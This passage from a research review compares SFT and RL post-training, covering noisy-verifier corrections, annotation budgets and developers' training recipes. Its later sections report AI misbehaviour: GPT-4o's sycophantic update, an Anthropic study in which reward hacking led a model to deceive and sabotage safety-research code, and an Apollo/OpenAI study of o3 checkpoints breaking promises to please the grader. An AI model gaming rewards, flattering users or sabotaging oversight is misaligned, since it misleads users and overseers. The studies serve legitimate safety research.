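which averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. In GRPO, however, this can't do much. If all questions have the same error rates, the correction shifts and stretches every score by the same amount, and normalisation cancels both changes. If the developer applies the correction after normalisation, it mainly makes the steps larger. Egashira and colleagues accordingly describe Cai and colleagues' correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

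A forward correction changes the weight of each answer in the update and needs only the false negative rate, $e$. For example, it can give accepted answers a weight of $e$ and rejected ones a weight of $-(1-e)$. With $e = 0.2$ and a false positive rate of $f = 0.1$, the average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones. On average, the update pushes down only wrong answers, which has the same effect as pushing right answers up.

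Cai and colleagues found that both corrections improved mathematics results over uncorrected training, and that the forward correction learned faster and stayed stable with more noise. They also had a small language model recheck the answers that the rule-based checker had rejected, to estimate the false negative rate during training. *Noise-corrected GRPO* similarly estimates how often rewards flip, then removes the resulting bias from the update.

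Zhu and Kang's results were much less favourable. They made half the answers in the mathematics key wrong and gave the forward correction the true error rates, which a developer would normally have to estimate. They also tried four other variants of GRPO. None of the five methods beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points behind training with a clean key. On the uncorrected SQL data, the forward correction left models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind, and one model did clearly worse with it than with ordinary GRPO.

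The conflict makes sense because the corrections assume that every question has the same error rates. If half the answer key is wrong, a forward correction might use $e = 0.5$ for every question, so accepted answers get a weight of +0.5 and rejected ones −0.5. On a question whose key entry is wrong, the wrong answer that matches the key still gets +0.5 and the right answer −0.5, because the average error rate can't be used to identify which entries are wrong.

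Marking some of the answers more accurately can help where a formula can't. Plesner and colleagues mention that *TinyV*, which reduces false negatives in checking mathematics answers, improved RL results. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty verifier with the perfect one at regular intervals. When they did this once every ten steps, most of the runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. In the "python" case, the model still collapsed, only a little more slowly, and they had to use the perfect verifier every second step to prevent the collapse.

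Even then, the models usually kept the trigger word, but they learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Because the faulty verifier then accepted every answer, it no longer affected training, and the models learned only from the steps that the perfect verifier marked.

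## Comparisons of the two methods at equal cost or equal data

Several groups have compared SFT and RL by dividing a fixed budget between them or by giving each the same amount of data. They found that a few demonstrations bring a large early gain, and that many ways of splitting a larger budget then give similar results. Most of the advantage in generalisation often attributed to RL disappeared when SFT got as many examples as RL, although the best of those examples came from a model that had already been trained with RL.

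### Dividing an annotation budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with SFT followed by DPO on school mathematics, instruction following, summarization and helpful conversation. They counted each demonstration and each preference label as one example and set total budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. SFT got 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each budget, and DPO got the rest.

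With fewer than 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, the best split was often one quarter demonstrations and three quarters preference labels. The split could matter more than the size of the budget. On three of the four tasks, 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 preference labels worked about as well as 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preference labels. In mathematics, however, the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

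Spending nothing on demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered a word problem with a bare number, while the preferred answers in the training data worked through numbered steps. DPO penalises departures from the reference model, so the steps are harder to learn when the reference model rarely writes them out. After training on 10,000 preference labels alone, the model wrote longer answers, but many of them rambled, and one kept repeating a line about the price of a pair of boots. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on SFT first largely fixed this and improved results on GSM8K by 15% to 20%.

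The mathematics runs without SFT also had some indirect help from demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues built the preference pairs by sampling answers from a Llama model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations, which they didn't count in the budget. A developer with no demonstrations would have had to build the pairs from the base model's much poorer answers.

DPO doesn't train a separate evaluator, so the generation-verification gap can't easily explain why preference labels were so useful here. A simpler explanation is that the first demonstrations teach the format, and after that the model learns more from a good answer paired with a worse one than from another good answer.

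### What an example costs

Comparing the two methods by number of examples is fair only if demonstrations and preference labels cost about the same. Raghavendra and colleagues recorded what they spent on GPT-4o for the mathematics data and took the prices of human work from earlier studies. In their budget study, Wang and colleagues estimated computing costs from measured training times. The table shows these figures scaled to 10,000 examples.

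| Cost of 10,000 examples | Demonstrations | Preference labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotation | $5,000–10,000 | $6,700 |
| GPT-4o annotation | $23 | $11 |
| Computing, cheapest case (SFT, 1 billion parameters) | $0.20 | – |
| Computing, dearest case (DPO, 8 billion parameters) | – | $3 |

Raghavendra and colleagues report one hour of computing at $1.75 for 10,000 examples, or about $0.00018 per example, which is within the range in the table. Their stated figure of $0.00001 per example seems to be an error.

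Computing costs matter more when a model writes the data, because they can add more than a quarter to the cost of preference labels. The table also leaves out GRPO, whose rollouts need extra computing. Long reasoning answers would further raise the cost of those rollouts, so a budget that counts only labels makes RL look cheaper than it is.

Raghavendra and colleagues repeated their comparison with demonstrations priced from one fifth to ten times as much as preference labels. At most of these prices, the best strategy was still to buy some demonstrations first and then spend more on preference labels. SFT alone was better only for small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper than labels.

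### How many splits are nearly as good as the best

Wang and colleagues used the same four tasks but looked for every split that came close to the best result. They tested budgets of up to 15,000 examples and based their main results on budgets of at least 5,000, because smaller ones gave erratic scores. With a tolerance of 10%, between 55% and 75% of the possible splits counted as close on most tasks.

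A 10% tolerance is generous. If the best split scores 80%, any split that scores at least 72% counts as near the best, and many gains in this field are smaller than eight points. The range of near-best splits can also be wide because training has little effect. On the helpfulness task, Qwen2.5 7B scored about 2.0 before training and only about 2.3 after training with a larger budget, so the choice of split could not matter much.

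An even split can fall outside even a wide range, because the range may not be centred on 50%. When Wang and colleagues tightened the tolerance to 5%, an even split fell within the range in only 20% of cases for Llama models on helpfulness, 40% for Llama on instruction following and 60% for Qwen2.5 on instruction following. Splits chosen by testing the smallest model in each family fell within it in 90% to 95% of cases. Testing five splits on a 1-billion-parameter model cost about $2, the same as training an 8-billion-parameter model once.

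The near-best range generally widened as models grew, up to 14 billion parameters. Part of this widening occurs because the tolerance is a percentage, which gives models with higher best scores a larger margin in points. With a margin fixed in points, the trend largely held for Qwen2.5 but reversed for Llama in mathematics. Wang and colleagues tested the largest model only with DPO, and only on mathematics and instruction following. They tested GRPO on Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters and found similar but noisier results.

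The range also tended to widen when demonstrations cost two, five or ten times as much as preference labels, which means that the choice of split makes less difference at those prices. The model may still be worse than it would be with cheaper demonstrations, because each range compares only splits at the same price.

The results change if computing time is the scarce resource, because DPO takes two to three times as long per example as SFT. Wang and colleagues represented this by counting each preference label as two demonstrations against the budget. In school mathematics, the near-best range for the smallest Llama model then shrank to a single split, even with a 10% tolerance. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it covered a quarter of the possible splits.

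### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

These budget studies test models on the same kind of task they were trained on. A common argument for RL is that its gains carry over better to tasks that differ from the training tasks. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules or visual appearance of tasks after training, including a task that involved navigating through street images. Models trained with RL generalized to the new versions, while models trained with SFT tended to fit the training rules and fail when the tasks changed. RL still needed SFT first to stabilize the model's output format.

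RL may have an advantage over SFT partly because it learns less from unhelpful problems. GRPO gets no signal from problems that the policy always or never solves, while SFT trains on every demonstration. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage in vision-language models to this implicit selection of medium-difficulty problems, and proposes filtering SFT data to close the gap.

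Another possibility is that SFT has usually had less data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,400 mathematics problems. The RL version used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. The SFT versions learned from answers to the same problems, written either by the stronger Qwen3-14B or by the RL-trained model. The researchers then tested all versions on mathematics and on twelve other reasoning benchmarks, in areas such as science, planning and flight booking.

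The initial SFT run used one correct rollout for each problem that the model generating the rollouts could solve, or about 15,000 examples. SFT did about as well as RL in mathematics but fell well short of it on the other reasoning tests, where RL raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

Hou and colleagues then increased the SFT data in two steps. They first gave SFT about 39,600 correct rollouts, as many as RL had produced, which brought it close to RL. They then added about 98,600 rollouts with wrong final answers, to match the total of about 138,000 that RL had used. The table shows average scores on the twelve tests outside mathematics.

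| Source of the SFT data | One correct rollout per problem | About 138,000 rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

With the smaller datasets, the best mixture took 70% of its data from the RL-trained model and 30% from Qwen3-14B, and scored 40.1. With the larger datasets, the 90% mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL. That difference is better described as a tie, because each average has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions alone, and Hou and colleagues trained each version only once. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half and also tied with RL, at 42.6 against 42.5.

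More training steps don't explain the improvement, because models trained for about as long on a smaller, repeated set of rollouts did worse on the tests outside mathematics. Training on wrong answers did no obvious harm, as in the earlier SFT experiments with wrong traces. Replacing about 10,000 wrong rollouts with correct ones changed the average by only 0.3 points, and two models used as judges rated 82% and 91% of the sampled wrong rollouts as having mostly correct steps.

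Some of the original gap may have come from the format of the answers. More than 70% of SFT's shortfall with one rollout per problem came from two related multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. On MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the scoring program probably failed to read many of its answers. On the other ten tests, RL still came first but by much less, averaging 44.7 against 43.2 for SFT on the RL-trained model's answers and 41.7 for SFT on Qwen3-14B's.

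### Why more rollouts per problem might help

Hou and colleagues think additional rollouts help because they show the model less common ways to solve a problem. They had another model label the methods in each rollout, such as symmetry arguments or modular arithmetic, and identified 138 methods. The dataset with one rollout per problem from the RL-trained model covered 101 of them, counting only methods that appeared at least 100 times, and the dataset with eight covered 132.

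To test the explanation, the researchers trained a model on rollouts that used only the more common methods. This model used rare methods successfully in 40 answers on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 for the model trained on all methods. The training data therefore affects which methods a model uses. The researchers report only these counts for this experiment, so it's unclear how much of the rise in the average score came from rare methods.

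They also analysed a very small transformer for which every question has $K$ correct answers, each reached by a different method. SFT strengthens each method according to its share of the demonstrations. If one method appears in 90% of them, the model learns it much faster than the rest. RL here rewards every correct answer equally, so the model learns all the methods about equally well. RL therefore succeeds on a new problem that only one method can solve, whichever method that is. SFT succeeds if that method's share of the demonstrations was at least $1/\log K$, but may fail at least half the time if it was below $1/K$.

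For $K = 100$, those limits are about 22% and 1%. Extra rollouts from the same source add more examples of a rare method but don't raise its expected share of the data. The theory therefore supports the value of variety more directly than that of quantity. It also assumes that RL can calculate its expected reward exactly, whereas a real run may never sample a rare method.

### The reward behind the best demonstrations

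The matched experiment doesn't show that SFT could have replaced RL, because its best demonstrations came mostly or entirely from a model that RL had trained on the same problems. The reward had already made some kinds of answer more common in that model's output, and SFT then copied the result. Anyone following this recipe has to pay for the RL run, generating the demonstrations, and SFT.

The verifier's judgements affected the largest dataset only indirectly, through the RL-trained model that wrote the rollouts and through the proportion of right to wrong ones. SFT treated right and wrong rollouts alike, so the new model got no signal about which were right. SFT could also pass on any habit that the RL-trained model had picked up from a faulty verifier, such as beginning every answer with "Certainly".

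SFT did much worse on rollouts from Qwen3-14B than on those from the RL-trained model, although Qwen3-14B was the stronger model. Even 138,000 Qwen3-14B rollouts raised the average only from 33.8 to 36.7. Two differences could explain the gap. The RL-trained model started as the same base model as the student, so its answers were closer to what the student would write, and the reward had also improved those answers. Hou and colleagues didn't separate these effects. One way to do so would be to train on the base model's own rollouts from before RL, with the same numbers of right and wrong answers.

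### When high SFT scores mislead

When RL follows SFT, the best demonstrations are those that lead to the best final model. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether a model's score after SFT predicts its score after RL. They trained hundreds of models on mathematics, using more than a million GPU hours. For Llama3-8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

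Two ways of raising the SFT score were particularly misleading. One was repeating the same data many times. Eight passes gave a better score than two after SFT, but a worse one after RL. The other was training only on the shortest examples, which are easy for the model to learn. This raised the SFT score faster than training on a random selection, but the final model was clearly worse.

SFT can raise a model's score while reducing the training signal available to RL. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 40% of the time. The first model scores higher, 50% against 40%, but all its rollouts for a given problem get the same reward, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. With eight rollouts per problem, the second model produces both right and wrong answers to a given problem 98% of the time.

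The number of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts predicts its final score after RL better than its ordinary SFT score does. When Kang and colleagues compared different selections of SFT data for Llama3-8B, the rank correlation with the final score was 0.69 for the ordinary SFT score and 0.94 for success within 64 attempts. For Mistral-NeMo-12B, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.98. Loss on held-out demonstrations also predicted the final score well, but only among models trained on data from the same source.

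Some repetition can still be useful. In most of their experiments, two passes over half the examples worked better than one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. Hou and colleagues found the opposite when they replaced new rollouts with repeated ones. One group tested mathematics and the other mainly tested reasoning outside it, so repetition may help a model master the training subject while doing less for its ability elsewhere.

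### When to switch to RL

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, advise developers to start RL only once SFT has stopped reducing the loss on held-out demonstrations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, started RL from different points in that training, and fitted a curve to each RL run to estimate the score it would reach with unlimited compute. The estimated limit was 80.7% when RL started early and 84.0% when it started after ten times as much SFT, when the held-out loss had levelled off.

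These limits are extrapolations, but measured scores for a smaller model, Llama3.2-3B, follow the same pattern. The best run that switched early reached 65.5%, while the best that waited until the loss levelled off reached 70.4%. But waiting too long did harm on a set of easy traces, where the estimated limit fell sharply once the held-out loss had risen more than 10% above its minimum.

This advice fits Kang and colleagues' warning about too much SFT, because both groups found held-out loss more useful than the SFT score for deciding when to stop. But they disagree about how much SFT helps. For Qwen3-4B, Kang and colleagues found that SFT raised the score before RL but didn't improve the final score, and sometimes lowered it. The model may already have learned much of what it could learn from those demonstrations.

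Llama3.2-3B, by contrast, could hardly do the task without demonstrations. The next table shows its average score on mathematics benchmarks in Ding and colleagues' experiments.

| SFT data | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 3.0% |
| 1,000 traces | 24.2% | 25.0% |
| 102,000 hard traces | 55.6% | 56.4% |
| 889,000 traces | 67.7% | 70.4% |

The model scored 2.1% before any training, so nearly all its rollouts were wrong and RL had few correct answers to reward. Demonstrations were the bottleneck for this model, since adding more of them helped far more than adding RL did, and the largest set also led to the largest gain from RL. With Qwen2.5-7B, which started out much stronger, RL alone quickly reached about 71.5%, ahead of the 69.8% SFT reached with similar compute. SFT later overtook it, peaking at 76.9%, and adding RL raised the score to 78.1%.

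The two methods had unequal data in that comparison. SFT had access to 889,000 traces from a much stronger model, while the RL-only runs used a subset of 37,000 problems. Ding and colleagues chose the subset because RL had done worse on the full set in preliminary tests. The compute figures also exclude training DeepSeek-R1 and generating the traces. The result shows how much a strong teacher's demonstrations can add, but it doesn't show that SFT makes better use of the same information.

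The same experiments also suggest that SFT does more than memorise. Training on mathematical traces raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, by 30 points to 57.0%. Ding and colleagues suggest that earlier studies reported smaller gains because they started from instruction-tuned models, while theirs started from a base model.

### Separating data, reward and the model's own outputs

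SFT and RL differ in several ways at once, so the next table lists what was varied deliberately in each comparison and what else changed as a result.

| Comparison | Intended difference | Other differences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More demonstrations or more preference labels | Kind of annotation | Source of the prompts and answers on some tasks |
| One rollout per problem or about eight | Amount and variety of data | Share of wrong answers |
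| Rollouts from the RL-trained model or Qwen3-14B | Who wrote the data | Closeness to the student; effect of the earlier reward |
| RL or SFT on the RL-trained model's rollouts | Training method | Fresh rollouts during RL, finished ones during SFT |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces or RL alone | Training method | A strong teacher; number of problems; amount of computing |

The second row shows the clearest effect of data. More rollouts raised SFT's average outside mathematics by five points, with the problems, the model that wrote the rollouts and the training method held fixed. Most of that gain came from the extra correct rollouts rather than the wrong answers added with them.

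The benefit of learning from the model's own outputs is harder to isolate. Demonstrations from a model closely related to the student worked much better than those from a stronger but less similar model, but the reward had shaped the closer model's answers. The advantage of fresh samples in *DeepSeekMath* is cleaner evidence because both datasets passed the same kind of check, although the reward still affected which samples the model learned from.

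None of these comparisons varied the accuracy of the reward. The budget studies changed the number of labels but not their quality, and the reasoning studies used the same kind of answer checking throughout. They can show that a developer has bought too few demonstrations, but not whether spending the same money on a better verifier would have helped more.

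## What developers report about training recipes and reward failures

Developers' reports show that between 2022 and 2026, language models largely replaced people as writers of demonstrations, and programs increasingly replaced reward models for scoring answers that a program could check. The failures developers have described in most detail came from rewards.

These reports rarely include controls. A new model usually differs from the last one in its pretraining, demonstrations and rewards, so a better score can't be attributed to any one of them. Developers also seldom publish failed recipes. How much of an input they use depends partly on its price, so a company may use millions of model-written demonstrations because they are cheap, even if something else limits the model's performance. Published failures may also overstate the share caused by rewards, because users can notice the effects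 of a faulty reward within days, while faulty demonstrations may only make the model's answers slightly worse.

### From written answers to comparisons

About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers for InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. SFT used roughly 13,000 prompts, the reward model used 33,000, and RL used 31,000 without human labels. For each of the reward model's prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers, which produced 6 to 36 pairs. The reward model therefore learned from roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

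Meta relied on comparisons even more heavily for Llama 2 in 2023. Touvron and colleagues found many of the millions of public SFT examples available to them poor or repetitive. Results improved when they replaced the public examples with a much smaller set of carefully written ones. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations because they judged that tens of thousands were enough. They also checked 180 demonstrations by hand and found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as the human ones. Meta then shifted its annotation effort to comparisons and collected more than 1.4 million.

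Touvron and colleagues also argued that people are more consistent as judges than as writers. SFT teaches a model to imitate an annotator's weak answers along with the good ones, whereas a reward model can learn to give weak answers low scores. People can also recognise an answer better than any they could write, which is an example of the generation-verification gap. Meta didn't test its decision by spending the same money on more demonstrations, but later budget experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues broadly support the decision.

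To keep the reward models accurate as the policy changed, Meta collected labels in weekly batches, using answers from its latest models.

### Rules for reasoning and reward models for the rest

When DeepSeek trained R1 to reason in 2025, it avoided learned reward models and instead used rules that checked final answers in mathematics, ran programs against tests and enforced a format. Its report gave the main reason as reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing the task as intended. Retraining the reward model to keep up with the hacking would also have taken more computing and complicated the process.

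DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with RL alone. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but the answers were hard to read and mixed languages. The model already solved about one problem in six before RL, so there were some successes to reward, which was not the case with Llama3.2-3B in Ding and colleagues' experiments.

For R1 itself, DeepSeek alternated between the two methods:

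1. SFT on a few thousand long, readable solutions.
2. RL with rule-based rewards, including one for keeping to a single language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 demonstrations. Some 600,000 were reasoning traces that the model from the second step had written and that had passed a correctness filter.
4. RL with rules for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

DeepSeek used reward models where it could not check answers with rules. It limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

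Lambert notes in *Q&A 3* that R1's training objective also included a KL penalty, although rules supplied most of the reward. He adds that the report on *Kimi K3* (2026) doesn't mention a KL penalty in the model's RL objective.

### Twenty-six million demonstrations

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia trained a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters. The table groups the SFT examples listed in the paper.

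| Subject | Demonstrations |
| --- | --- |
| General conversation | 10.6 million |
| Code | 5.3 million |
| Mathematics | 5.2 million |
| Science | 2.7 million |
| Using tools, terminals and software projects | 1.8 million |
| Following instructions and reading long documents | 1.0 million |
| Safety | 4,000 |

The total is nearly a thousand times Llama 2's. Other models generated almost all of these answers, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, generated more than half. The difference in scale doesn't prove Meta wrong, because Meta paid people to write answers for a general assistant, while much of Nvidia's data is long reasoning, and models tend to keep getting better at reasoning with more examples.

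Nvidia filtered its competitive programming data by running each program against test cases when they were available. For problems without test cases, it generally kept the longer traces, assuming they showed more thorough analysis. Yang and colleagues don't report a run without these filters, so it is unclear whether the filtering helped more than it did in the OpenThoughts experiments.

The RL stages used several kinds of evaluator:

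| Skill | Source of the reward |
| --- | --- |
| Following checkable instructions, such as a word limit | Program |
| Science questions, tool use and structured output | Automatic checks |
| Writing answers that people prefer | Reward model that compares pairs of answers |
| Answering questions about long documents | Judging model |
| Competitive programming | Test cases |
| Repairing code in projects that mostly can't be run | Judging model |
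| Repairing code in projects that can be run | Compiler and unit tests |

Nvidia used learned evaluators mainly where a program couldn't do the checking, and it took precautions against particular errors. In competitive programming, Yang and colleagues used a strict pass-or-fail reward to avoid reward hacking. In preference training, they adjusted scores for length and gave a bonus to answers that were both good and short. For code repair with a judging model, they ignored any prompt on which no rollout scored above 0.5, because such prompts made training less stable. Normalisation may explain the instability, since it enlarges small and possibly mistaken differences between the scores of bad answers.

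The competitive programming RL stage used only 3,500 problems, each hard enough that GPT-OSS-120B failed at least one of eight attempts. The SFT data for the same skill contained about 4.2 million traces. This reverses the usual preference for small SFT sets and large RL sets, at least when counting prompts. But each RL step produced 2,048 new programs, and checking them took seven minutes on 384 processor cores.

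Yang and colleagues also compared an automatic grader with human experts, though they used the grader for testing, not for rewards. The grader, a DeepSeek model, marked each proof 64 times. Its average mark for proofs from another developer's model was 73.8, while the experts had given 61.9. The team then changed the rule so that a single mark of zero made the whole proof score zero, and the result fell to 57.7. They chose this rule after comparing the grader's marks for this one model with the human marks, so it may work less well for other models.

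### Where RL added most

Wang and colleagues report that RL after SFT helped unevenly in an earlier Nvidia model, the 14-billion-parameter version of the first Nemotron-Cascade. Its coding demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1-0528.

| Test | After SFT | After RL | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 84.9 | 85.1 | 89.9 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 81.1 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
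| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 63.1 | 74.6 | 73.3 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 24.3 | 41.7 | 38.0 |

The student was ten points behind its teacher in programming after SFT but slightly ahead after RL, so the teacher's ability didn't limit the final model. RL added little to general knowledge, which fits the view that a model learns most of its facts in pretraining.

The gain in mathematics was also small. For the second model, Nvidia dropped the separate RL stage for mathematics, although final answers are easy to check. Yang and colleagues say the SFT model was already strong in mathematics. They also found that some RLVR training shortened the model's reasoning, which could make it worse at mathematics.

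They used the SFT model as a mathematics teacher in a method called on-policy distillation. The policy writes its own answers, as in RL, but another model supplies the training signal. The advantage of each token $y_t$ is

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.25, the advantage is 0.69 and the token becomes more likely. Unlike GRPO, this method corrects each token separately. On a test of difficult open-ended requests, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5 to 85.5, while 160 steps of RL with the reward model reached 80.7. The comparison doesn't count the training that produced the teachers, one of which had been through RL with that same reward model. An earlier reward had therefore shaped the data that made RL look unnecessary, as in Hou and colleagues'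 matched comparison.

### SFT after RL, and experts who write verifiers

The order of SFT and RL also varies. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. For that model, the team ran RL first, training five copies on search, office work, tool use, science and following instructions. A verifier scored the outcome of each task. The team then merged the copies' weights, looked for remaining weaknesses, and used SFT to correct them, such as unfamiliarity with the formats of some agent software.

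The RL took 4.7 days and the SFT 8.6. These times understate how much compute RL used, because the team trained the five copies in parallel. They also leave out the demonstrations of agents at work that the team mixed into an earlier stage, between pretraining and post-training. Lambert says this intermediate stage and SFT are now almost indistinguishable in some ways. Counts of SFT examples from different years may therefore not measure the same thing.

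People still do some of the work, but they may now write tests instead of answers. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports RL on 1,700 expert-built tasks, without any new demonstrations. For 700 of the tasks, experts also wrote verifiers that the model couldn't see. The starting model, Kimi K2.7 Code, improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20.0 points. On the longest tasks, it solved 5 of 20, up from 1. The results suggest that expert-built tasks and verifiers can be worth buying for a model that already has strong coding skills. They don't show whether the same experts would have helped more by writing demonstrations.

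### User approval as a reward

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what happened a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains such updates with SFT on answers written by people or models, followed by RL on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. This update added a new signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

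Changing the weights can do this even if no signal becomes less accurate. Suppose a frank answer gets 0.8 from the primary signal and 0.4 from user feedback, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of the primary signal | Weight of user feedback | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

With the first set of weights, RL makes frank answers more common. With the second, it makes flattering ones more common.

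The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests before launch, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The trial couldn't provide an independent check on the new reward because its measures included the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the reward also used.

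OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on 25 April, changed the system prompt two days later to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about the model's behaviour block a release even when user trials go well.

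This is a plausible case of a systematic reward error reaching very many users, but it isn't a controlled test. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. OpenAI hasn't published how much weight each signal had, or results from a run that left out only the user feedback.

### Exploited coding rewards and wider misbehaviour

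A reward error can also affect behaviour on tasks the reward never covered. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about how to exploit coding rewards, then trained it with RL on real Anthropic coding tasks they knew were exploitable.

The model's behaviour on unrelated tests got worse at about the point when it learned to exploit the rewards. The model became more willing to deceive people and cooperate with malicious requests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Faulty demonstrations can cause misbehaviour to spread in a similar way, but here no one had shown the model examples of the wider misbehaviour.

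Ordinary safety training only partly repaired the damage. Further RL on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three changes helped more: preventing the exploits, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during RL that exploiting the reward was acceptable in this setting. The model given this third change still exploited the reward more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour was 75% to 90% lower.

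The third result is the most informative because the faulty reward stayed in place and the model kept exploiting it. The wider harm must therefore have depended partly on how the training presented the exploits. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that the harm spreads because a model that exploits one evaluator learns a general strategy of looking for places where the evaluator is easier to satisfy than the task. This hypothesis would have to explain why changing the instructions could prevent most of the spread.

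Unlike most developers' reports, this one compares different versions of the same training. But the researchers deliberately chose exploitable tasks and told the model about exploits, so the results don't show how often ordinary training has such effects.

### Siding with the grader

Even when the reward is right throughout training, it can be unclear what the model has learned. It may have learned to do what its developers want or to do whatever it thinks the grader will reward, and its answers look the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two.

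They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy uses the style its grader prefers 80% of the time and the second uses that same style 30% of the time, the difference of 50 percentage points measures how far the model favours the grader's preferences over the other party's. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how any model behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

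Højmark and colleagues applied this to several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused RL run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On coding tasks, later checkpoints tended to side more with the grader. When the documents set two other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training, so a general improvement in learning from documents can't easily explain the trend.

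Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% case. Its honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports the same pattern on a second honesty test.

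The researchers checked the method on models whose leanings they already knew. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whether a model had learned to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. A version of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards leaned towards the grader by 86 points on one coding choice, against 33 for the ordinary version. A similar model based on Kimi K2.5 had learned to exploit rewards less thoroughly, and its leaning changed far less.

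The trend comes from a single RL run, and its strength varied between coding tests. Unlike the o3 that OpenAI released, the checkpoints had no safety training. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader.

If the finding holds more widely, a more accurate evaluator would stop RL from rewarding bad answers, but a policy that aims for the grader's approval could still behave differently when it believes that the grader would reward something else or that no one is grading. More training examples may not remove this tendency either, since such a policy can score as well on them as one that shares its developers' aims.
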